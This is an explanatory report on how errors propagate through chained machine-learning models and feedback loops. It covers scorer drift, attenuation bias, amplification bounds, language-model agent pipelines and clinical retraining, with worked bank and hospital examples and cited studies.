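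The change in the scorer also distorted comparisons between papers. One group of researchers compared their new method for making language models less toxic with older methods, whose scores they took from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the new method's output a few months after publication, its main toxicity measure had fallen from 33.2% to 23.6%. Anyone who compares a new score for one method with an old published score for another will mistake part of the change in the scorer for a difference between the methods.

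The newer Perspective scores may well be more accurate than the older ones. The rankings were unreliable because they mixed scores from different versions, and they would be unreliable whichever version was right. Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to keep a fixed set of texts, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the results differ. This will no longer be possible after Jigsaw closes the service on 31 December 2026, the date given in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

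Many users also no longer knew what the score meant. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw scaled the scores to a test set in which half the texts were toxic, and researchers then converted them to yes-or-no labels, often without reporting the threshold. Suppose a score of 0.62 meant a 62% chance of toxicity in that balanced set. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, the same evidence would give a comment only about an 8% chance of being toxic, by Bayes' rule. A researcher who counted every comment above 0.5 as toxic would greatly overstate how many were.

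### When predictions become data

Statistical analyses also use model outputs. An analyst at the bank might want to know whether customers with a higher fraud risk miss more loan repayments. The true risk X is unknown, so the analyst uses the model's estimate X̂. Suppose repayments follow a straight line, and the estimate equals the truth plus random noise:

Y = β₀ + β₁X + ε

X̂ = X + η

Here β₁ is the effect the analyst wants to measure, and the noise η is unrelated to both X and ε. Regressing Y on X̂ gives a slope of Cov(X̂, Y) / Var(X̂). Since the noise is unrelated to Y, the numerator is β₁ · Var(X), the same as without noise. The denominator grows to Var(X) + Var(η). The analyst therefore finds

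slope = β₁ · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(η))

The fraction is less than 1, so the estimate is too close to zero. Statisticians call this attenuation bias. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Drift can make this bias look like a change in the world. If the noise variance is a quarter of the true variance, the analyst finds 80% of the real effect. If the scorer then gets noisier and the ratio rises to a half, the analyst finds 67%. A yearly report would show fraud risk becoming a weaker predictor of missed repayments, although customers had not changed.

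The formula depends on the kind of error. Suppose X̂ is the average true risk of customers with the same inputs, as it would be for a perfectly calibrated model. Then the error is unrelated to X̂, and the slope is correct as long as those inputs affect repayments only through the true risk. When drift spoils the calibration, an analyst can no longer rely on the slope being correct.

Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, propose a correction that needs no true values of X:

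1. Split the cases at random into two halves.
2. Match each case in the first half with the most similar case in the second, judging by the model's inputs.
3. Run the model on both, which gives the original prediction X̂ and its match's prediction W.
4. Estimate the effect as Cov(W, Y) / Cov(W, X̂).

If the errors in the two predictions are independent, the numerator is β₁ · Cov(W, X) and the denominator is Cov(W, X), so the noise cancels and β₁ remains. Canen and Enamorado tested this on simulated documents with a true effect of −2. The table gives the typical error of each estimate (the root mean squared error) when the predictions contain little noise:

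| Documents | Ordinary regression | Split-sample correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.177 | 0.248 |
| 20,000 | 0.168 | 0.112 |
| 50,000 | 0.173 | 0.087 |

The correction does better in all but the smallest sample, where it does worse because good matches are harder to find. In a reanalysis of speeches in the German parliament, it raised the estimated effect of gendered language on other members' reactions by 50% to 100% for most outcomes. It also raised the estimated effect of political risk on Chinese firms' spending on poverty relief. One would expect larger estimates after removing attenuation, but nobody knows the true effects in either case.

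The method works only if errors vary independently from case to case, but model drift often produces errors that similar cases share. If a scorer overrates one hotel payment abroad, it probably overrates the matching payment too. When Canen and Enamorado simulated an error common to all documents, the correction lost nearly all its advantage. At medium noise, the correction's typical error was 0.92, compared with 1.01 for ordinary regression. To correct this kind of error, an analyst needs true outcomes for at least some cases.

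### Checks that repeat the answer

A person or department between two systems can stop an error only by checking evidence other than the first system's output. The bank's investigator does this by phoning the cardholder. If the investigator instead confirmed every held payment with a score of 0.62 as fraud, 38 of every 100 payments recorded as confirmed frauds would be genuine.

Equifax's handling of disputes shows what happens without that independent look. The company receives about 765,000 disputes a month from people who say their credit files are wrong. According to the CFPB, it usually forwards a dispute about a debt to the company that supplied the information, which replies with a two-digit code indicating whether the entry is accurate. In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the reply without any review, even when it held information that contradicted the reply. Its staff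 did not look at most of the documents people submitted online, although company policy required them to.

Such a check can make an error harder to remove. The customer may receive a letter stating that Equifax has verified the disputed entry. If the customer disputes the same entry more than twice within 90 days without new information, Equifax's policy is to presume that the later disputes are frivolous. Equifax settled without admitting or denying these findings. The findings concern the company's rules and software, not how readily an individual reviewer accepts a wrong answer from a machine. The order now forbids Equifax to adopt a supplier's reply without evaluating it, and requires the company to identify suppliers that may be failing to investigate disputes properly.

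## When do small errors grow along a chain, and when do they fade?

The same wrong credit score can leave one borrower's loan unchanged and raise another's interest rate. The outcome depends on each stage's amplification factor, which measures how strongly the stage responds to an error in its input. A stage with a factor of 2 doubles the error it receives, and one with a factor of 0.5 halves it.

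### A bound on the total error

Suppose stage k should compute a function f, but the model deployed there computes a slightly different function g. If every earlier stage had been right, stage k would receive x. It actually receives x′, so the error so far is e_(k−1) = |x′ − x|. The error after stage k is |g(x′) − f(x)|. Adding and subtracting f(x′) splits this into two parts:

e_k ≤ |g(x′) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f(x)|

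The first part is the stage's own error on the input it received. Call its largest possible value ε_k. The second part is the inherited error after the stage has processed it. If f never changes by more than L_k times the change in its input, then

e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k · e_(k−1)

L_k is the stage's largest amplification factor. For five stages with the same ε and L and a correct starting input, the bound is ε · (1 + L + L² + L³ + L⁴). With ε = 0.02, it gives:

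| Factor at each stage | Bound after five stages | First stage's share of that bound | Bound after ten stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 2.27 |

With a factor of 0.5, extra stages hardly matter, because the sum can never exceed ε / (1 − L) = 0.04. The best stage to improve is probably the one that contributes the most error, which is the first stage in a chain that amplifies errors and the last stage in this one, where it contributes about half the total.

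An exact version exists for answers that are simply right or wrong. Let a be a stage's error rate when its input is correct, and b its error rate when its input is wrong. If e_(k−1) is the share of wrong inputs, then

e_k = a + (b − a) · e_(k−1)

Here b − a takes the place of L, and it can't exceed 1 because a and b both lie between 0 and 1. (It is 0.98 in the earlier five-stage calculation, where no stage repairs a mistake.) Wrong answers can therefore accumulate along a simple chain, but one wrong answer can't become several unless several decisions use it, as when many lenders buy the same credit score.

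The first formula gives an upper bound, which a real system may never reach. The bound is only as accurate as the measured values of ε and L. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that the errors of fitted models diverge outside their training data and compound when models are chained. If drift brings unfamiliar inputs, values of ε and L measured before launch may be too low.

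### Thresholds

There is no limit to how much a hard threshold can amplify an error. At the bank's blocking threshold of 0.90, an error of 0.01 can move a payment's score from 0.895 to 0.905. This changes the decision from 0 (don't refuse) to 1 (refuse), a change 100 times as large as the error. For a payment that scores 0.89995, an error of 0.0001 is enough to change the decision, and the factor is 10,000.

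Counting the cases near the threshold is more useful. Suppose the scorer starts rating nearly every payment 0.01 too high, and 2,000 payments in every million should score between 0.89 and 0.90. The error pushes those 2,000 over the threshold, so the bank wrongly refuses them. If each wrong refusal counts as an error of 1, the average error in the decision is 0.002, a fifth of the error in the score. A team that looked at averages would conclude that the threshold shrinks errors, even though it turned an error of 0.01 into a wrong refusal for each of those 2,000 payments.

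A chain with hard thresholds can still be stable. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (Péron, Calafiura and colleagues, 2025) studied software that reconstructs the paths of particles from the marks, or hits, they leave in a detector. One model scores possible links between hits, and the software drops every link that scores below 0.05. A second model scores the remaining links, and a fixed rule joins the best ones into tracks.

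The researchers ran the models 100 times with random parts switched off. About half the variation in the second model's scores came from the first model, but the share of particles whose tracks the software found varied by only about 0.05%. It probably helps that most scores are close to 0 or 1, so few links lie near a threshold, and that a track counts as found if it contains half of the particle's hits, which leaves room for some wrong links. However, the 0.05% describes a total, so tracks lost in one run and gained in another cancel out.

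The second model was also badly calibrated and gave low scores to many true links. With thresholds tuned to those scores, including one as low as 0.01, the software found 94.4% of the particles. After the researchers recalibrated the scores and adjusted the thresholds, it found 94.5%. A constant error in the scores can therefore do little harm if the consumer's threshold is tuned to them. Problems start when either the scores or the threshold change without the other. According to Péron and colleagues, a naive threshold on the uncalibrated scores would lose a large number of true links.

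### When errors have a shared cause

The bound assumes that all errors point in the same direction. If five stages each have a factor of 1 and add an error of 0.02 in an independent random direction, some of the errors cancel and the typical total is √5 × 0.02, or about 0.045. If a shared cause, such as a wrong exchange rate, pushes every stage the same way, the total is 0.10.

For right-or-wrong answers, the effect of a shared cause depends on how the system combines its components. Suppose each component is wrong in 2% of cases:

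| | Final errors if mistakes are independent | Final errors if all components fail on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Five stages in a row, all of which must be right | 9.6% | 2% |
| A model and a checker, either of which can prevent an error | 0.04% | 2% |

When stages in a simple chain make mistakes on the same cases, they do less damage than if their mistakes were spread across different cases, because fewer cases are spoiled overall. But a checker misses any mistakes it shares with the stage it checks. If the bank's investigators relied on the same faulty country field as the fraud scorer, their review would catch none of the errors that field causes.

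### A better model that harmed its consumers

Making an upstream model more accurate can make the models that use its outputs worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-defeating improvement if the new upstream model does better on its own test but at least one downstream model does worse on its own test, even after being retrained on the new outputs.

They compare a downstream model with the best one possible and split the gap into three parts:

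| Part of the gap | What it measures | How a better upstream model can widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream error | The loss that remains even with the best possible consumer of this output | A model gets better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, so a consumer that identifies breeds loses the detail it needs |
| Downstream approximation error | The extra loss because the chosen type of consumer is too simple | The new outputs are more accurate, but a consumer that can only draw straight boundaries can no longer separate the classes |
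| Downstream estimation error | The extra loss because the consumer learned from limited data | The best rule for the new outputs is more complex, and the consumer has too few examples to learn it |

When a consumer uses two upstream models, part of the upstream error depends on how well those models fit together. Wu and colleagues call this part the upstream compatibility error. Suppose two models make opposite mistakes, and a consumer has learned to combine their answers into the right one. Correcting one model removes information that the consumer was using. The consumer also loses information if the improved model becomes a copy of the other, because it then receives the same answer twice.

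Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for self-driving cars. It starts with pairs of images from two cameras mounted side by side. A model estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far the point shifts between the two images. Nearby points shift more than distant ones, so software can convert disparity into depth:

depth = C / disparity

C is a constant that depends on the cameras. Detectors then use the resulting 3D map to find cars and pedestrians.

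The researchers trained one version of the upstream model to minimise depth errors and another to minimise disparity errors. The second version did better on the upstream test, which measured disparity, with an average error of 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the first. The table shows the detectors' average precision, which summarises, on a scale of 0 to 100, how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms.

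| Average precision in 3D | First version | Second version | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN detector | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet detector | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN detector | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet detector | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

For cars, the likely explanation is that the upstream test did not account for how distance amplifies disparity errors before they reach the detectors. By the formula above, a small disparity error δ changes the depth by about δ · depth² / C, so the same error distorts depth four times as much at 40 metres as at 20. Most cars were relatively far away. The second version reduced the disparity error within 20 metres from 1.32 to 1.21, but raised it between 20 and 40 metres from 1.11 to about 1.2.

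The pedestrian result has a different cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the second version was more accurate. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were noisier in the second version, and this probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the second version beat the first with both detectors, by 34.20 to 30.53 and by 46.14 to 44.10. Point-RCNN's 34.20 was still no better than the 34.42 it had scored with the first version and the full training data.

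The fall of about one point for cars is small, and the scores have no margins of error, but it occurred with both detectors and again when the researchers scored the detections from a bird's-eye view. Perfect disparity would have raised every score greatly, so upstream accuracy clearly matters. But average accuracy can improve while the errors that matter most to a downstream system get worse. A new fraud scorer could be more accurate around 0.90 and less accurate around 0.01, which would improve the bank's automatic blocks but make its credit limits worse. The fraud team would have to test the new version on both tasks to find this out.

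### Models that correct other models

Opposite errors also arise when one team compensates for another team's model, as in the earlier example of travellers' scores. Sculley and colleagues use the term "correction cascade" for a stack in which the compensation is a trained model and other teams train further models on its output. For example, the travel-card team's model might subtract 0.08 from scores that are 0.08 too high, and the business-card team's model might then use the corrected scores.

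Now the fraud team removes three quarters of the scorer's error:

| | Scorer's error | Correction | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |
| After the improvement | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

The bound ignores the direction of errors, so here it falls from 0.16 to 0.10 while the actual error rises from 0 to 0.06.

Retraining would solve the problem here, unlike in the driving experiment. But the travel-card team has to retrain its model before the business-card team does, and each may wait months for true outcomes. The travel-card team could have avoided this by training a separate model for travellers, or by persuading the fraud team to give the scorer the inputs it needs to rate travellers correctly.

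### Chains of language-model agents

Agents pass text to each other, so it is less obvious what numbers to put into the bound. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtain them by running each question twice, once normally and once with an inserted error such as a changed date. Another language model compares the two runs and scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed, for four kinds of error: wrong facts, invented content, departures from the source, and irrelevance.

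Their method, called REPA, then estimates two things for each agent from training questions. The first is how the inserted error and the messages from earlier agents combine in the agent's input. The second is how a change in the input carries over to the output. Both are matrices, because one kind of error can lead to another. The prediction for each agent is

output change = M · (B · inserted error + P · output changes of earlier agents)

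B and P describe how the input is put together, and M describes the agent's response to it. This is the recursion from the bound, with matrices in place of L. REPA applies it agent by agent to predict how much the final answer will change. For a new question, it requires only the inserted error and the connections between agents.

The researchers tested REPA on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate. They compared REPA with a direct regression, which predicts the final change from the inserted error and leaves out the agents in between.

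| | REPA, three models | Direct regression, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the measured response | 0.84, 0.85, 0.83 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 |
| Average error of the predicted change | 0.24, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 |

The mean rank correlation was 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for direct regression, so local measurements are a good guide to which conditions are the most fragile. They are much less useful for predicting the size of the damage, where REPA was only slightly better than direct regression. In a wider test on ten sets of questions, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. A team could reasonably use REPA to choose between two arrangements of agents, but not to forecast how many answers will be wrong.

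The same approach can help find a faulty agent. When the researchers disabled one agent, the agent whose output had changed most was the disabled one in only 43% of cases. Allowing for the change each agent inherited from earlier ones raised this to 77%.

Yu and colleagues also measured what happens when agents share a source of error. When one agent received a false fact, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When every agent that read the shared input received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. Part of the difference arises because more agents received an error, but a shared error also leaves fewer agents with the correct fact to contradict it. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without inserted errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the agents shared one.

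The evidence is limited because all three models come from one family and the researchers inserted the errors deliberately. They also gave the model that scored the changes information about the inserted error, with an instruction to ignore it. This may have made the responses look more predictable than they are.

### Whether a later stage can recover the answer

A wrong message does less harm if the next stage can work out the right answer for itself. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in September with 120 maths problems and a chain of four agents, one each to extract the facts, set up the calculation, carry it out and format the answer. The researchers inserted a bogus step and a wrong answer into the first agent's message. The three later agents saw only the previous agent's message in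 one version of the test, and also saw the original problem in the other.

The table shows the number of problems solved. The factor is b − a from the exact formula, which here is the share of all 120 problems that went unsolved because of the fault.

| Model | Previous message only: no fault, fault | Factor | With the original problem: no fault, fault | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 68, 25 | 0.36 | 104, 72 | 0.27 |
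| Qwen3-8B | 83, 24 | 0.49 | 97, 69 | 0.23 |
| Phi-4 | 100, 23 | 0.64 | 99, 70 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24, 16 | 0.07 | 46, 44 | 0.02 |

Bu and colleagues summarise the results as retention, which is accuracy with the fault divided by accuracy without it. Retention was 0.23 to 0.67 when agents saw only the previous message and 0.69 to 0.96 when they also saw the problem. These figures slightly overstate how much seeing the problem protects against faults. For Qwen3-14B, it helped almost as much when there was no fault, because the chain was already losing information between stages. The reduction in the fault's proportional effect is clearly larger than chance only for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. Llama solved so few problems that the fault had no detectable effect.

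Showing the problem to the agent immediately after the fault produced most of the benefit. For Qwen3-14B, that alone raised retention from 0.37 to 0.76 and added only about 60 tokens (short pieces of text) to the 918 the chain already used per problem. The gain depended on the problem's content, since retention fell to 0.22 when the researchers replaced every word of the problem with a blank. Passing on all earlier messages did not have the same effect, because the faulty message was among them.

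Adding an agent to inspect the work helped only if that agent could see the problem being solved. An inspector that could see it solved 36 to 61 percentage points more of the problems than one that could not. On both Qwen models, the inspector that could not see the problem did not change any item's result. On Phi-4 and Llama, it lowered the accuracy of a fault-free chain by 19 and 13 points, respectively.

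These results cover only one kind of fault, in problems with a checkable answer. All four models were open-weight and run with extended reasoning switched off, and a stronger model might notice a bogus step without help. Even with no fault, a single direct request beat a chain that left out the original problem on three of the four models, which raises the question of whether to build the chain at all.

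### How much of the final error is inherited?

Showing that upstream errors do harm is easier than showing that they cause most of the final errors. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few direct measurements. It uses a chain of language models to process peer reviews of scientific papers. An early stage sorts each comment by topic. In one branch, a later stage decides who was right when authors disputed a reviewer's comment. PhD students checked the results for 50 papers, and the researchers weighted each entry by its number of words.

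The later stage was wrong 31.41% of the time when the sorting was correct and 47.45% of the time when it was flawed, so the factor, which is the difference between the two rates, is 0.16. But 89% of the words had correct sorting, so only 15.73% of the wrongly judged words came from entries with flawed sorting.

Even that figure probably overstates the role of inherited errors. If sorting errors had no effect on later judgments, about two thirds of those words would still have been judged wrongly, at the ordinary error rate of 31.41%. By the exact formula, perfect sorting would have reduced the overall error rate only from 33.2% to 31.4%. Deng and colleagues point out that some papers are harder to judge than others, and a difficult comment can cause mistakes at both stages, so the true gain might be even smaller.

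In a second branch, which dealt with disagreements between reviewers, only 3.17% of the wrongly judged words came from entries with upstream errors. There were only two such entries, so the figure adds little evidence.

Inherited errors were a small part of the total mainly because the later stage was so unreliable on its own. If a better model erred on only 1% of correct inputs, with the same factor of 0.16 and the same 11% of flawed inputs, its overall error rate would be 2.8%, and nearly two thirds of its errors would be inherited. Compounding therefore deserves more attention as the individual stages improve. In a chain with a weak stage, it is better to fix that stage first.

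### Errors that expire

Time can also limit the damage. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, model the errors of a self-driving car's perception software. They distinguish primary errors, which a module makes on its own, from propagated errors, which an upstream error triggers. With one upstream module, the rate of errors at time t is

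λ(t) = λ₀ + the sum over past upstream errors of α · e^(−β(t − t_j))

λ₀ is the rate of primary errors, and t_j is the time of an upstream error. Each upstream error raises the rate by α, and the effect then fades at a speed set by β. Adding up the effect over time shows that one upstream error causes α/β propagated errors on average, which is another form of amplification factor. If α is 0.2 per second and β is 0.5 per second, the factor is 0.4. If the effect faded ten times more slowly, the factor would be 4.

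Pan and colleagues assume this decay because a car constantly receives new data, which correct or override earlier mistakes. They do not derive the decay from data. They apply the model to errors they inserted into a driving simulation, at rates based on published results for snow, rain and fog. The model holds λ₀ constant, so it leaves out any drift in the modules themselves.

Decay helps most with isolated errors. Fog that lasts an hour keeps causing new errors, and the rate of propagated errors settles at the upstream error rate times α/β. Many business systems also replace their data far more slowly than a car does. The bank's credit-limit model uses each fraud score for three months.

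### Conditions for growth and for fading

Several conditions usually act at once:

| | Errors tend to grow or persist when | Errors tend to fade when |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The amplification factor is above 1, or many cases lie near a threshold | The factor is well below 1 and few cases lie near a threshold |
| Causes | One fault affects several inputs, or a model and its checker | Errors are independent and partly cancel |
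| Evidence | A stage sees only the previous output | A stage can consult the original source |
| Time | The system stores the wrong value and keeps using it | New data soon replace it |
| Reach | Many decisions use the same output | One decision uses it |
| Updates | The upstream model changes and its consumers don't | Teams test and adjust the consumers along with it |

The same error can fade in one downstream step and grow in another. The fraud scorer rates nearly every payment 0.01 too high, so some payments that should score just under 0.50 enter the review queue. Investigators there phone the customers and release the genuine payments. This takes up staff time, but the error goes no further. At the automatic block, the same error leads to 2,000 wrong refusals per million payments, and some of the refused customers complain within hours.

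The credit-limit model is the most exposed. A customer whose 60 payments should average 0.010 now averages 0.020, which doubles the apparent risk. If the 60 errors were independent and equally likely to be up or down, they would typically shift the average by only about 0.001. Because they all point the same way, averaging removes none of the error. Investigators' calls won't reveal it either, because they don't phone customers about payments that score 0.02.

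## What happens when a model's outputs shape the data it later learns from?

In the chains described so far, errors travelled one way, from a model to its consumers. In a feedback loop, the model's output also changes the data its owner later uses to test or retrain it.

A model's outputs can shape later training data in three ways. A decision can determine which outcomes anyone sees. People can act on a correct warning and prevent the outcome it predicted. The output can also become a label or text that a later model learns from.

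### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose the bank's fraud scorer gives 0.92 to a certain kind of hotel booking, although only 20% of such bookings are fraudulent.

1. The bank blocks the bookings automatically.
2. The bank learns that a booking was genuine only if the customer complains.
3. The bank retrains the scorer on payments that went through, which include no bookings of this kind.
4. The new scorer has no evidence against the high score and may well repeat it.

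If the scorer had given these bookings 0.05 instead, they would have gone through, and disputes would have exposed the error within months. Retraining can therefore correct a scorer where it is too lenient but not where it is too strict. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they decline.

The bank can break the loop by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block and training on the outcomes. If the scorer is well calibrated, at least 90% of those payments will be fraudulent, so letting through 100 a month at an average of £80 would cost at least £7,200 a month. A lender that approves random applicants it would normally decline loses money when they default, and may wait years to learn whether they repay.

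In other systems, reviewers see the false alarms but few of the missed cases. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit-checking system that adjusts its own rules after every 500 cases. Analysts review every case the system flags but only 5% of those it clears. If a batch contained 20 false alarms and 20 missed cases, they would find all the false alarms and, on average, one miss. Software that fixed the most common visible errors would loosen the rules and miss even more cases. If the 5% is a random sample, the team can estimate the total number of misses by multiplying the number it finds by 20, but the sample has a 36% chance of including none of the 20 misses. The system therefore tests every proposed change on a separate pool of cases before adopting it.

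Observing outcomes selectively can also enlarge a small initial difference. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that if a city allocates police officers only in proportion to the crime they discover, it eventually sends them all to the area that started with a slightly higher crime rate.

### Warnings that prevent the outcome

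A correct warning can later look like a false alarm. In an example from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a model predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians treat a high-risk patient with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure never falls. The hospital's records now show a high risk score but no drop in blood pressure.

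Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 0.60 risk of deteriorating under ordinary care, and its alerts prompt extra treatment that halves the risk. Only 30 of them deteriorate, so in a calibration check the model appears to predict twice the true risk. A model retrained on these records would give similar patients a score of 0.30. If that is too low to trigger an alert, clinicians will stop giving the extra treatment, and 60 of the next 100 such patients will deteriorate.

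*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated how treatment affects monitoring by changing the recorded outcomes of some patients a real model had flagged. The measured AUROC fell significantly as the simulated treatment became more common and more effective, although the model's predictions had not changed. A hospital that relied on the measured AUROC might therefore stop using a model that was saving lives.

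Steady measured performance can also be misleading. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted chance of survival, more of those patients die, and the deaths seem to confirm the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies conditions in which a model harms patients while still ranking them accurately by risk. It also finds that a decline in ranking accuracy may be a sign that the model is helping.

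### Where repeated retraining leads

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a lender may charge a borrower more because a model predicts default, and the higher payments make default more likely. Standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), a distribution that depends on θ, the parameters of the deployed model. Each round of retraining then follows the rule

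θ_(t+1) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t)

A model is stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data that its own use produces.

One of their examples, which uses a biased coin but also works for loans, shows the difference. Half the borrowers are risky (X = 1) and half are safe (X = −1). The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θX, and the actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real difference between the groups and ε is the strength of the predictions' influence.

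When μ and ε are both 0.2, a model trained before any deployment predicts a default rate of 0.70 for risky borrowers. Deploying it raises their actual rate to 0.74. A model retrained on the new data predicts 0.74, and deploying that model raises the rate to 0.748. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 0.75, where θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25 and retraining no longer changes the model.

The optimal model, where "optimal" refers only to prediction loss, has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). It predicts a default probability of 0.83 for risky borrowers, of whom 77% then default. Its mean squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions push outcomes closer to certainty and make them easier to predict. Few lenders would want accuracy that comes from making risky borrowers default more often.

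Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

In the general theorem, ε is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an amplification factor for the whole loop. In the loan example, each round shrinks the distance to a fifth of what it was.

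If the condition fails, retraining may or may not converge. Another of their examples can be read as a medical alert with a treatment that always works. The model predicts an event, so clinicians treat the patients and no events occur. The retrained model then predicts no events, so nobody gets the treatment and the events return. Retraining alternates between these two models forever. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems.

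### Holding some people out

A hospital may not want its risk score to converge. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors match the strength of treatment to the score, the score might settle at 30%. That score would be accurate, because the milder treatment it prompts leaves the patient with a 30% risk, but full treatment would lower the risk to 10%.

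One proposed way to estimate the risk without the score's influence is a randomised holdout. The hospital picks some patients at random, calculates no score for them and treats them according to usual practice. It then trains the next version of the model only on those patients. Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace this group, because the score influenced who went untreated.

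The people held out are at a disadvantage. In the paper's main example, a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Women in the holdout go without the score, so doctors target the aspirin less accurately and the women's risk is higher. A smaller holdout exposes fewer women to this higher risk but makes the score less accurate for everyone else.

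Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. At that rate, eight times as many patients would raise the cost about fourfold and halve the cost per patient. The cost of any method that leaves a lasting bias in the score grows in proportion to N. They conclude that refusing to use a holdout can be the less ethical choice. The argument is strongest for a score used across a country, because a single hospital has fewer patients to benefit from each person it holds out.

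### A simulation with 130,000 patients

The best-known study of these loops in medicine is a simulation by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, which a medical journal published in revised form in 2023. They used intensive-care records from two hospital systems, one in Boston and one in New York, and altered the recorded outcomes as if doctors had acted on a model's warnings. They examined three scenarios:

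- A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it on the altered records.
- A hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then develops a new model for death. Preventing a kidney injury sometimes prevents a death, which alters the new model's training data.
- A hospital uses both models at once. Acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition, so the other prediction is out of date.

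In the first two scenarios, the percentage in the table is the share of correct warnings that prevented the outcome. In the third, it is the share of correct warnings that changed the patient's care. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom the model raises no alarm, with the threshold set to catch 90% of patients with the outcome. Effective accuracy counts only predictions that are correct and still valid.

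| Scenario | Warnings acted on | Measure | Without the effect | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death model, retrained once | 5% | AUROC | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Death model, retrained once | 5% | Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| New death model after a kidney model | 5% | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| New death model after a kidney model | 50% | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Both models, kidney predictions | 10% | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.44 |
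| Both models, kidney predictions | 75% | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.33 |

In the second row, false alarms among every 1,000 survivors rise from 560 to 730. That is a severe loss from so few prevented deaths, but it comes from a single period. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell less, from 0.60 to 0.48. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives a published range of 9% to 39% for the loss from one retraining, and the second row is at the top of that range.

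The simulation also assumed that neglect would kill 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe. If 100 of every 1,000 patients die, these settings would prevent four or five deaths among patients who looked ill and add about four among patients who looked well. To catch 90% of the deaths in such records, a retrained model may have to raise many more alarms. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining is harmful even without neglect, but the table's figures for the two retraining scenarios include neglect.

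Most evidence about these loops still comes from simulations. The closest to field evidence is a 2025 conference poster about CHARTwatch, a model that has warned of deteriorating patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented the outcome. The simulated rate closest to what they observed was 10%. In simulated retraining based on such estimates, any one retraining lowered the AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. A loss of less than 2% is much smaller than the drop from 0.82 to 0.74 in Vaid's simulation, although the models and patients also differ.

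Both groups tried removing the affected patients before retraining. Colacci and colleagues found that this may help. In Vaid's simulations, it did not fully restore performance and left fewer examples of an already rare outcome. A hospital with no record of which warnings doctors acted on also can't tell which patients to remove, so it may have to discard every patient the model flagged.

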